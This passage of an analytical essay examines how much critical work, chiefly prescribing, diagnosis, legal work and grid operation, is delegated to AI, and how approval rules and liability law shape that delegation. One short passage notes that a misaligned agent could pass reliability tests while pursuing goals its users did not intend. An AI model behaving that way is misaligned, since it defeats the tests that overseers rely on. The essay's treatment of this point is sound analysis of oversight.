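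The tasks those hours go to matter more for delegation. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked workers which of their occupation's ten most important tasks they performed, and for which of those they regularly used generative AI. They call adoption "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, more than a fifth of workers use it, but there is no task for which more than 70 percent do. Use is lowest in personal services and in tasks that involve manual work or direct contact with people or equipment. Bick and colleagues note that some of this work involves care or safety, where responsibility or liability "may limit" use. We would expect this if the objection were right, but the survey can't separate the effect of liability from chatbots' inability to do physical tasks such as lifting a patient.

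The same study contains some evidence that shallow use may not last. Experienced users apply AI to more of their tasks, and people whose main tasks suit AI are more likely to use it for their other tasks. Bick and colleagues suggest that workers make a one-time effort to learn the tool and can then use it across their work. If so, learning would delay adoption, as Narayanan and Kapoor say, but each worker's delay would mostly come at the start.

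Firms use AI mainly for work that is far from critical. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, analyzed additional questions that the Census Bureau asked businesses between November 2025 and January 2026. Of the firms using AI, 57 percent used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing, followed by strategy and IT. Two-thirds used it only to augment tasks that people perform. The remaining third is the closest official figure to a count of firms that delegate tasks to AI, but it is a loose one, because it would include a shop that lets software write its product descriptions, where a mistake endangers nobody.

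### The dispute over doctors

Medicine is a critical function with unusually good data, and the two sides openly disagree about how much doctors use AI. In the AI Futures Project's reply to the normal-technology essay, Alexander cites a study in which "76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decision-making". He says this feels right to him as a doctor in the San Francisco Bay Area, where he and a growing number of his colleagues ask language models to check treatment plans for problems. Narayanan and Kapoor answer with a survey by the American Medical Association, the largest US doctors' organization. By their account, about 12 percent of doctors in 2024 had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 percent in 2023.

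Neither side describes its source quite accurately. The 76 percent comes from a poll by the trade publication Fierce Healthcare and Sermo, a social network for physicians. *The expanding role of AI chatbots in clinical decision-making* (2024), from the medical reference service epocrates, gives the sample as 107 physicians. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points. A more serious problem is that only physicians who already used general-purpose language models could take part, as the American Hospital Association explains in *Are AI Chatbots Ready to Aid in Clinical Decision-Making?* (2024). The poll therefore found that 76 percent of doctors who used such models used them for clinical decisions, and it doesn't measure the share of all doctors who did so.

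The AMA's survey has a better sample but a less suitable question. In November 2024, the AMA gave 1,183 practicing physicians a list of 15 uses of AI and asked which ones they currently incorporated into their practice (American Medical Association, 2025, *Physician sentiments around the use of AI in health care*). Twelve percent chose "assistive diagnosis". The phrase mentions neither chatbots nor second opinions, and it could easily cover software that marks suspicious areas on a scan. The survey could also miss much of the relevant use. A doctor who types a treatment plan into ChatGPT between appointments may not think she has incorporated this into her practice, and nothing on the list describes it well.

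The two results are compatible. If about 16 percent of all doctors had used general-purpose models in late 2024, and 76 percent of those used them for clinical decisions, then about 12 percent of all doctors would have used them that way. The true share was probably higher, given what the AMA's question leaves out, but neither survey supports a figure near 76 percent.

Use has grown since then, mostly outside diagnosis. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* polled 1,692 physicians in January and February 2026, of whom 1,342 answered the question about uses. Assistive diagnosis had risen to 17 percent. Summaries of medical research and standards of care had tripled, from 13 to 39 percent, and were now the most common use. The AMA's headline figure of 81 percent of physicians using AI includes 9 percent who weren't sure which AI tools their practice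 offered, so it should be corrected to 72 percent. The 2026 report splits the 2024 headline figure of 66 percent in the same way, into 48 percent who used AI and 18 percent who were unsure. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that a "majority of doctors" used AI in 2024 before arguing that most of the uses were mundane, but it may not have been a majority.

A much larger study uses usage records instead of doctors' memories. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital examined how 950,000 American doctors, physician assistants and nurse practitioners used OpenEvidence, an AI service that answers clinical questions. Harvard Medical School summarized the results in October 2026 in *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. The service grew from 355 monthly users in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, and these clinicians sent it 270 million queries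 over the period, or about 280 each. Just over half of the queries were about clinical decisions, especially treatment, and 13.9 percent were about diagnosis. Clinicians often asked about fields outside their own specialty.

These figures favor Alexander on reach. Hundreds of thousands of clinicians came to consult AI about treatment within two and a half years, in a profession that adopted electronic records slowly and, according to study co-author Anupam Jena, only after the government stepped in. The figures also show that the argument about 12 percent was partly about the wrong task, since doctors ask AI about treatment far more than about diagnosis. But they don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's main point. Narayanan and Kapoor denied only that doctors would hand AI their decisions, and a log of questions doesn't record what the doctor did with the answers. In the Sermo poll, 97 percent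 of respondents said they did at least some vetting of what the models told them. Doctors may overstate how carefully they check, and "some vetting" could mean a glance, so these numbers are consistent with effective delegation in medicine being either rare or already common.

### Hours and influence

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people confuse deployment with diffusion, which depends on how many people use a capability, for how long and for what. Their best example is "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Almost a year after these models appeared in ChatGPT, fewer than 1 percent of users used them on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor also object to a popular chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. They say the chart compares ChatGPT with services such as Facebook, which are of little use until a user's friends join,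 and that two months is too short for people to change how they work.

In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, the historian of technology Lee Vinsel (2026) describes the spread of generative AI tools as "totally normal, and boring even." In his account, a few enthusiasts show what is possible, and most people wait until a tool's usefulness is obvious.

Later use of the thinking models, however, gives some support to the forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor report that use of these models rose dramatically once OpenAI released GPT-5, which chose the appropriate model automatically. Users had needed an easier way to select a model, rather than years to learn a new skill. Slow adoption can end in a week when the cause is an awkward product, but not when it is the need to reorganize a factory.

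Alexander argues that hours of use are a poor measure of influence. People spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon, he writes, and it has still changed how they shop. He also cites the tariff schedule that the Trump administration announced in April 2025, which resembled what several chatbots recommended when people asked them for a tariff formula. If an official did get the formula from a chatbot, one short session affected world trade. The administration denied this, and nobody has established what happened, so the example is more useful as an illustration than as evidence. Even without it, hours of use are a poor measure, because a grid operator needs only a minute to accept an AI system's advice to cut power to a city, while a doctor who uses AI all day to transcribe her dictation may delegate nothing important.

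Hours of use are also a poor measure of delegation, because surveys of workers count the time people spend using AI and miss functions that run with nobody involved. If a bank lets software block suspicious payments automatically, and the clerks who used to review its warnings move to other work, the share of hours assisted by AI falls even though delegation has increased. Low intensity is therefore weak evidence that delegation is rare. High intensity would also be weak evidence of widespread delegation, because a person who spends six hours a week with an assistant is still there to make the decisions.

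Alexander also cites a survey in which 51 percent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. That figure doesn't show whether they used it to draft emails or to decide who gets a benefit, and Narayanan and Kapoor warn that most tasks are mundane even in high-risk fields.

### Large reach, small economic effects

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in their 2025 guide that ChatGPT's early growth soon slowed, since it apparently took another year to go from 100 million to 200 million users. That slowdown didn't last, and the number of users is now the weakest argument that adoption is slow.

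The economic effects are much smaller. Bick and colleagues ask workers who used generative AI in the past week how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. The answers imply that AI saved 2.2 percent of all work hours in the second quarter of 2026, up from 1.6 percent in late 2024. If workers turned every saved hour into additional output, output per hour would be about 2 percent higher than without AI, and the increase in time savings since late 2024 would have added around 0.4 percentage points a year to its growth. But workers are guessing at these savings, and they surely don't spend all the saved time on more work. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest the effects are also small because the parts of a job that AI speeds up are rarely the bottlenecks.

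Employment has changed little so far. Bonney and colleagues found AI-related job cuts in only 2 percent of firms, though cuts were more common among firms that had built AI into more of their functions. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) finds that some firms substitute AI for labor, but cautions that demand for labor across the economy could still rise.

These results count against forecasts of a sudden economic transformation, but AI can be given critical functions without raising output or cutting jobs. Functions whose failure would be catastrophic are also a small part of the economy, so AI could take over many of them without noticeably changing any national total.

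### What a measure of delegation would record

A useful measure would start from decisions instead of users. For a particular kind of decision in a critical function, such as changing a patient's medication, let *a* be the share that AI makes and carries out alone, and *h* the share that AI proposes and a person approves. Let *e* be the fraction of those approvals in which the person would have accepted whatever the system proposed. The delegated share is then:

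D = a + h × e

Suppose a hospital's AI changes 2 percent of prescriptions by itself and proposes changes to another 50 percent for a doctor to approve. If doctors would approve whatever the AI proposed in a tenth of those cases, the hospital has delegated the decision on 7 percent of prescriptions. If they would do so in nine-tenths of them, it has delegated 47 percent. A survey of AI use would give the same result either way.

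The fraction *e* is hard to measure. A doctor who approves nearly everything may be inattentive, or may be working with a system that is nearly always right. To tell which, a hospital would have to safely insert some wrong proposals and count how many the doctors caught. For the risk argument, the measure should also cover how much harm a wrong decision could do, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether staff could still do the work if the system failed. It should also include whose model each organization uses, because a hundred hospitals that depend on one model could all fail on the same day.

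None of these surveys collects this information. Bick and colleagues ask which tasks AI helps with, and the AMA asks which uses doctors have adopted. Chat records from AI companies aren't a good substitute. Bick and colleagues compared their survey with studies of conversations with Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Microsoft's chatbots, and found that no two of the four sources agreed closely about which tasks people use AI for (every correlation was below 0.4). This seems to be mainly because researchers can rarely tell a user's occupation from a conversation. A request to edit a paragraph could come from a student or from someone revising a reactor's emergency procedures. More than 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations were classified as editing written material, a task listed for occupations that employ only 2.4 percent of workers.

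Narayanan and Kapoor also want better measurement, and plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents on standard tests, into an early warning system for capabilities that could transform particular fields. It would track what agents can do rather than what people have put them in charge of. The Census Bureau is closer to measuring the latter, since it already asks firms whether AI only augments tasks. The Bureau could ask firms whose AI does more than that what decisions the tasks involve and whether a person has to approve the result. The answers would still depend on what respondents know, and about a tenth of the firms in its late-2025 surveys didn't know whether they used AI at all.

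## Safety testing, approval and licensing

In the United States, a hospital that wants AI to change prescriptions by itself faces two kinds of rules. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell such software as a medical device, and the law limits who may prescribe. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor cite the FDA's supervision of devices and the EU's AI Act as examples of how governments enforce "extremely strong" limits on the speed of adoption in highly consequential tasks. These limits mostly depend on what a company claims its product is for and on who formally performs an act, so AI can influence many critical decisions without triggering either kind of rule.

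### One product's path through the FDA

In April 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, the first AI system it allowed to make a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the images. This was formal delegation, though of a small decision. The program looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. Clinic staff photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in 12 months.

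The company that made IDx-DR began by defining the product's intended use, because the FDA judges a product against what its maker says it is for. The intended use was narrow, covering only adults with diabetes who had no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and it specified the camera. To get evidence for that use, the company tested the software on 900 patients at ten primary-care sites. The software caught about 87 percent of the patients who had more than mild retinopathy and correctly cleared about 90 percent of the others.

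Most medical AI reaches the market through 510(k) clearance, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. IDx-DR had no equivalent, so it went through the De Novo procedure, which is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires the most evidence. The FDA decided on IDx-DR about three months after the application, but the company was already eight years old. Most of the delay came from developing and testing the product. Later competitors could reach the market faster by citing IDx-DR as the equivalent product.

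A company normally needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A law passed in late 2022 lets it instead submit a plan that lists future changes and explains how it will test each one. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. Such a plan could cover retraining the software on images from a new camera, but probably not extending it to a new disease. This option is more useful to a developer who controls the whole product than to one who builds on another company's language model, because the supplier may replace that model every few months.

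After a product goes on sale, its maker must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA. Reporting works best when a failure is obvious. A patient whom IDx-DR wrongly clears may lose some sight years later without anyone connecting the loss to the test.

### European duties and professional licenses

The EU's AI Act covers more sectors. Its "high-risk" category includes many medical devices, safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas and electricity, and systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a public benefit. Providers must manage a system's risks throughout its life, check the quality of its training data, document its design, and make it keep logs. The system must be suitably accurate, robust and cybersecure, and people must be able to understand, override and stop it. Organizations that use the system must assign competent people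 to oversee it, and providers must report serious incidents. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

Few AI systems given critical functions will need permission from a regulator. An independent body usually inspects a medical device before sale, but the provider of software for an electricity grid assesses its own product and signs a declaration that it complies. Providers in some sectors can also conclude that their system is not high-risk because it only prepares a decision or performs a narrow procedural task.

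Licensing restricts people rather than products. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (ABC News, 2026) reports that US state and federal laws reserve prescribing for licensed medical professionals. Under these laws, a program could not prescribe drugs even if it were shown to choose them better than any doctor, because it would still not be a licensed professional. A licensing requirement is therefore a stricter barrier than a test, but officials can lift it without waiting for any evidence.

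Lawyers have a similar monopoly. *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) identifies three bottlenecks between capable AI and better access to justice. First, rules against unauthorized practice of law and limits on which businesses may offer legal services can keep consumers from using AI and discourage experiments. Second, litigation is adversarial, so when both sides become more productive, each can make more work for the other. When documents became digital, for example, parties used the growing mass of files to burden their opponents. Third, judges need time to resolve disputes and lawyers need time to understand contracts, which limits how much AI can speed up the process without a loss of oversight.

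Of these bottlenecks, only the licensing rules keep AI out of legal work, and they still let lawyers use it. Competition between litigants encourages both sides to use more AI. The pace of human judges slows the system only as long as people insist on real human judgment, and a long backlog gives a court a reason to insist on it less. Curl and colleagues also discuss ways to ease the bottlenecks, including regulatory sandboxes, in which officials suspend some rules for a supervised experiment.

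### The sepsis model that hospitals installed first and tested later

Epic, which makes electronic health records, released a model in 2018 to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model gives each hospital patient a risk score from 0 to 100 and alerts staff when the score exceeds a threshold. Hundreds of American hospitals installed it.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the model's scores for 27,697 patients over 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. The model's area under the curve was 0.63, which is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without sepsis. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1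 is perfect. At the hospital's threshold, the model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67 percent, even though it raised alerts in 18 percent of all stays. Staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, and about 38 to find one with sepsis whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time.

Epic had reported much better performance. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that, according to one of the validation's authors, Epic used a different definition of sepsis, based on billing codes, and its analysis wasn't wrong.

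Another problem was that the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the model was partly detecting their suspicions, and an alert that depends on an order comes too late to be much help. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the orders as a feature "from the future" that would be unavailable in actual use, but this isn't quite right, because an order appears in the live record as soon as a doctor enters it.

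*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this mattered in 77,582 hospital stays. The area under the curve was 0.87 when every score up to discharge was counted, and 0.62 when only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis were counted. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when the analysis also excluded scores from after the first sign that doctors were testing for or treating sepsis. Antibiotics were only part of the explanation, since the model did worse before doctors ordered blood cultures than before they ordered treatment.

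Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems, each of which had tuned the model on its own data. The area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and was only slightly lower when based only on scores from before doctors recognized sepsis. False alarms were still common, and staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within the next 12 hours.

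Narayanan and Kapoor use the Epic model to explain why complex AI spreads slowly where safety matters. Its history is good evidence that such products need independent testing, but weak evidence that testing slows their adoption. Hundreds of hospitals used the first version before anyone had adequately evaluated it, and without FDA authorization. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan results, more than 100 organizations were still using it. It was also not a particularly complex model. Kamran and colleagues describe it as a penalized logistic regression, which is closely related to the simple statistical methods that Narayanan and Kapoor say still dominate in consequential decisions.

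### A demanding test that AI passed

Swedish researchers tested AI much more strictly in breast-cancer screening. Two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 105,934 women received either this standard double reading or a version with AI. In the AI group, software estimated the risk of cancer in each mammogram, assigned it to one or two radiologists accordingly, and marked suspicious areas for them. The AI therefore replaced the second reading of mammograms it rated low-risk, but a radiologist still read every mammogram.

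Earlier results from the trial showed a 44 percent cut in the reading workload and 29 percent more cancers detected, AuntMinnieEurope reports in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. If workload means the number of readings, each mammogram in the AI group was read an average of 1.12 times instead of twice, so about 88 percent were read only once.

The researchers mainly tested whether more cancers were missed without those second readings. They counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening. The AI group had 1.55 per 1,000 women and the other group had 1.76, a ratio of 0.88. The 95 percent confidence interval was 0.65 to 1.18, and its upper end was just below the limit of 1.20 that the researchers had set in advance. AI-supported screening also detected 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent for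 standard reading, with the same rate of false alarms.

This is strong evidence for a limited form of delegation. The AI alone decided which mammograms needed a second radiologist, but it never cleared a woman by itself. The evidence took almost five years to produce, from the first enrollments in April 2021 to publication in January 2026. Better software couldn't have shortened that by much, because interval cancers take up to two years to appear. A health service that wanted to remove the remaining radiologist would need new evidence, which could take a similar time to produce if the service held the change to the same standard.

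### Testing a system that can do many things

An AI agent, which uses tools such as browsers and databases to carry out tasks for a user, is harder to test than software that reads mammograms. It may do well on average and still fail when someone repeats or rewords a request. Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this gap between capability and reliability in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks. They ran each task five times, reworded instructions, made tools fail and changed the format of data.

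Their twelve metrics cover consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. The metric for consistent outcomes is the easiest to follow. If an agent succeeds in a share pₜ of its attempts at task t, its score over T tasks is:

C = (1/T) Σ (2pₜ − 1)²

A task that the agent always solves or always fails contributes 1 to the sum, while one that it solves half the time contributes 0. Both agents in Narayanan's keynote example are 70 percent accurate. The one that always solves the same 70 percent of tasks scores 1, and the one with a 70 percent chance on every task scores 0.16. The second agent would complete the same task five times in a row only 17 percent of the time.

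Rabanser and colleagues found only small gains in overall reliability over 24 months of model releases, with moderate improvement in customer service and almost none on general tasks. Most agents handled broken tools well, but many did worse when the instructions were reworded. Newer models broke fewer rules and gave more accurate confidence estimates, but their consistency improved little.

The gap explains why firms supervise agents today, but it is a poor basis for forecasting decades ahead. The study used only two sets of tasks, and companies have since released stronger models. Rising accuracy will also eventually force consistency up. An agent that succeeded at least 95 percent of the time on every task would have a consistency score of at least 0.81.

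That would still be far too low for some critical functions. The US Federal Aviation Administration aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. To show this with 95 percent confidence by testing alone, a manufacturer would need about three billion hours without such an error, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Engineers therefore rely heavily on analysis of the design, and nobody can yet analyze a large neural network well enough to show that it meets this standard. This obstacle is much harder to remove than a slow approval procedure.

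A misaligned AI system could still pass a reliability test. Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its users did not intend. Approving systems based on such tests could therefore let through the dependable but misaligned ones that worry Christiano.

### Software that needs no approval

Some medical software avoids FDA review because the law doesn't count it as a device. The law firm Cooley explains in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) that in 2016 Congress exempted certain clinical decision support, which is software that advises health professionals. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyzes medical images or signals. The software must also be intended to let professionals review the basis for its advice, so that they don't rely primarily on that advice to make a decision.

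In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its interpretation of these criteria. It now intends not to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria. The law firm Arnold & Porter points out in *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) that the agency doesn't define "clinically appropriate". Another firm, Covington, regards the change as a softer stance within the same overall approach (*5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026). The FDA didn't ask for public comment first, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls unusual for revisions of this size. The FDA's commissioner said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

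The exemption gives developers a reason to leave a doctor formally in charge. A program that chose and ordered a treatment would need FDA review, but one that recommended the same treatment to a doctor might not. The law requires that the doctor be able to check the recommendation, but not that she actually check it. The rule therefore prevents the decision from being formally delegated to a program without review, but a doctor can still delegate it in practice by accepting recommendations unchecked.

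General chatbots face even less scrutiny before doctors use them. The FDA bases its oversight on the use a maker intends, and the maker of a general chatbot can say that it isn't meant for diagnosis or treatment. Doctors can consult it anyway, because the agency doesn't regulate how they practice. A doctor who follows bad advice may be liable for malpractice, but only after a patient is harmed. This helps explain how clinicians could start using AI for treatment questions so quickly, while the Swedish screening trial needed years to justify removing some second readings.

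### Utah suspends the rules

Regulators can also remove a barrier deliberately. In January 2026 Utah used a regulatory sandbox to begin a pilot in which Doctronic, an AI chatbot, renews prescriptions. According to ABC News, patients confirm their identity on a website and answer questions about their medical history, and the system checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. If it finds no problem, it can renew the prescription and send it to a pharmacy. Otherwise it refers the patient to a doctor.

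Doctors reviewed every renewal in the first phase, but in July the company expected to fully automate renewals soon. Five AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversaw the program. The head of the state's medical licensing board said he and his colleagues had learned of it from the news. In March, 11 members of the board asked the state to stop the program, citing the risk of side effects and drug interactions.

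Doctronic's executives consider their AI part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and would not say whether they had asked the FDA for permission. The FDA has signaled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The state waived the licensing rules that would apply to a doctor, and the FDA has so far not applied its rules for devices.

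Renewals are a modest start because a doctor has already chosen the drug. But in October Utah added three pilots, which cover first prescriptions for acne, more prescription refills, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). Nolla Health's acne service starts at $4.99 a month and has three stages of physician review (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). Two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also joined the experiment (Bruce, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, 2026). Texas and Wyoming are waiving rules for AI too, and legislators in Iowa and Idaho have proposed licenses for AI medical services.

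Utah is roughly following the path that Narayanan and Kapoor expect, in which a system is shown to work on minor tasks before it is given major ones, but it moved from renewals to first prescriptions in nine months. A review phase proves more when doctors check more cases. If they checked 1,000 renewals and found no serious error, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 1,000, or 3,000 serious errors in a million automated renewals.

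### Which critical functions face prior approval

The barriers in the United States are very uneven:

| Function | Barrier before AI can be used | Main way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Flight controls and reactor protection | A regulator must approve the equipment | No easy one |
| Diagnosis from medical images | FDA authorization | A doctor can ask a general chatbot |
| Advice to doctors on treatment | Often none | None needed |
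| Prescribing | A professional license | A state waiver, or a doctor who approves what AI proposes |
| Representing clients in court | A professional license | A lawyer who relies on AI |
| Operating the power grid | Certification of the operators, but no general approval of the software that advises them | An operator who follows the software |

The need for approval is a convincing objection to the delegation forecast where AI would directly control dangerous equipment, and a delay of decades is plausible there. The objection is much weaker where AI advises a person who makes the final decision, as in most of medicine and law and much of the work in a grid control room. A license can keep that person in her job for decades without determining how much of the decision she leaves to the AI.

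Regulators usually examine one product at a time, for one intended use, so there may be no agency that assesses the catastrophic risk of many approved products failing together because they share a model.

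## Liability and insurance

Approval rules can keep an AI product from reaching patients. Even where no approval is needed, a hospital may hesitate to use AI because it could be sued and have to pay if the AI harms a patient. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor attribute slow adoption in high-consequence tasks mainly to safety and regulation. Critics who also cite liability need separate evidence that it slows delegation to AI, and some evidence suggests otherwise.

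### Who pays when an AI system errs

Suppose an AI system recommends ten times the correct dose of a drug, a doctor approves it, and the patient dies. The family could sue the doctor, the hospital that deployed the system or the company that developed it.

Most such claims would be for negligence, which is a failure to take reasonable care. The doctor was negligent if a reasonably competent doctor would have noticed the error. The hospital was negligent if it bought the system without checking it or ignored earlier mistakes. The developer was negligent if it skipped tests that a careful developer would have run. The family has to prove that one of them was negligent and that this caused the death, not just that the system's output was wrong.

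Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for its employees' negligence at work, even if its managers did nothing wrong. This rule is hard to apply to software, because a program isn't a person who can be negligent. A hospital pays if its staff pharmacist carelessly sets a fatal dose, but if an AI system sets the same dose, and the hospital chose and monitored that system with care, the patient's family may have no negligence claim against the hospital or its staff. The hospital could then reduce its liability by replacing the pharmacist with the AI system, whereas the objection predicts that liability will discourage such replacements.

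Strict product liability could close this gap, because it makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product however careful the manufacturer was. American courts have long disagreed about whether software counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims go ahead against the chatbot company Character.AI over the suicide of a 14-year-old user, but she did not decide whether the chatbot was defective. Even where the doctrine applies, a plaintiff who claims that a product's design is defective often has to show that a safer design was feasible, which is hard to do for a neural network.

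Courts have more easily rejected the idea that nobody is responsible for an AI system's mistakes. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia disagreed, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded the customer about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but few judges seem likely to accept the airline's argument.

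In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley is suing the supplier of screening software that many employers use. He alleges that the software rejected him for more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal judge in California ruled that he could sue Workday as the employers' "agent" (someone who acts for another), because they had allegedly delegated to it their traditional task of rejecting applicants. She did not decide whether Workday had discriminated. The ruling applies discrimination law, so it doesn't govern a claim for a fatal dose, but it does treat delegation as a reason to hold the supplier responsible.

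### Europe's new product rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive counts software, including AI, as a product. Manufacturers must pay for harm from defective products regardless of fault, and Covington (2025) expects more claims, partly because people can also recover damages for psychological harm. The directive applies to products that reach the market after December 8, 2026, a date the EU corrected from December 9 (Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026). Older products stay under the previous rules unless a substantial modification or update brings them under the new ones (Jones Day, *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026). Developers update AI systems so often that few are likely to stay under the previous rules for long.

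National governments have been slow to write the directive into their own law. In August 2026, Reed Smith found that three of the 27 member states had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain, had made no visible progress. A person generally can't use an EU directive against a private company until national law implements it, so victims in some countries may have to wait.

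Several provisions deal with the difficulty of proving what went wrong inside a complex product. A court may presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the claimant faces "excessive difficulties" in proving it for technical or scientific reasons. Courts can also order a company to disclose evidence in an understandable form. EUbusiness reports that victims will always have a company within the EU to claim from, even if the manufacturer is elsewhere.

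Manufacturers can escape liability under the directive by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time of release was not advanced enough to reveal the defect. This defense could matter a great deal for misaligned AI, because a developer whose model passed every known test before it misbehaved would surely try it. Finland excludes the defense, but Germany is keeping it for most products. The directive also compensates only individuals, and only for certain kinds of harm, such as injury and damage to private property, so a company that lost a week's production in a blackout could not claim under it.

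In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made negligence claims easier by letting courts presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Hospitals and other deployers therefore still face mostly national negligence rules, and Europe's reform increases liability more for those who build AI than for those who decide whether to delegate to it.

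### A hospital's calculation

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand reduced negligence to a comparison, in a case about a barge that broke loose with nobody on board. A person owes a precaution if its burden B is less than the probability P of the harm multiplied by the loss L:

B < P × L

More exactly, P is how much the precaution lowers the probability of harm. Judges and juries rarely calculate anything, but the formula describes what they weigh.

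Suppose a hospital is considering replacing the pharmacist who sets doses of a blood thinner with AI. The numbers here are invented. The AI causes a serious injury in 3 of every 10,000 decisions, and the pharmacist in 1 of every 10,000. An injury costs the patient $400,000 on average, and the pharmacist costs $30 more per decision than the AI. Keeping the pharmacist lowers the probability of injury by 2 in 10,000, so P × L is 0.0002 × $400,000, or $80 per decision. Since $30 is less than $80, the hospital has a duty to its patients to keep the pharmacist.

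If injured patients are sure to collect compensation, a hospital that cared only about money would also keep the pharmacist. With 100,000 decisions a year, dropping the pharmacist would save $3 million but cause 20 extra injuries, for which the hospital would owe $8 million.

Most injured patients never collect damages. If fewer than three in eight did so in this example, the hospital would save money by dropping the pharmacist. Localio and colleagues (1991) compared medical records with malpractice claims in New York and estimated that fewer than 2 percent of negligent injuries led to a claim. Severe injuries probably lead to claims more often, and hospitals also fear bad publicity, so they have more reason to worry than this figure suggests. Still, a critic who expects liability to keep pharmacists in charge has to assume that hospitals react to the threat of lawsuits far more strongly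 than the payments alone would justify.

### When the standard of care requires AI

The same formula favors delegation once the AI becomes safer than the pharmacist. Suppose a later version injures 1 patient in 20,000, while the pharmacist still injures 1 in 10,000. Switching to the AI would prevent $20 of harm per decision and save $30, so the hospital would be negligent if it did not switch. It could keep the pharmacist to check the AI's choices, but if that lowered the injury rate only to 1 in 25,000, the check would prevent $4 of harm per decision at a cost of $30, and the hospital would have no duty to provide it.

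Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau argue in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019) that once machine diagnosis is demonstrably better than human diagnosis, a doctor or hospital that fails to use it without a good excuse will risk malpractice liability for any wrong diagnosis. They predict that insurers and hospitals will then insist on its use within a fairly short time. They expect cost, and the differences between large teaching hospitals and rural practices, to affect the speed of this change but not its direction.

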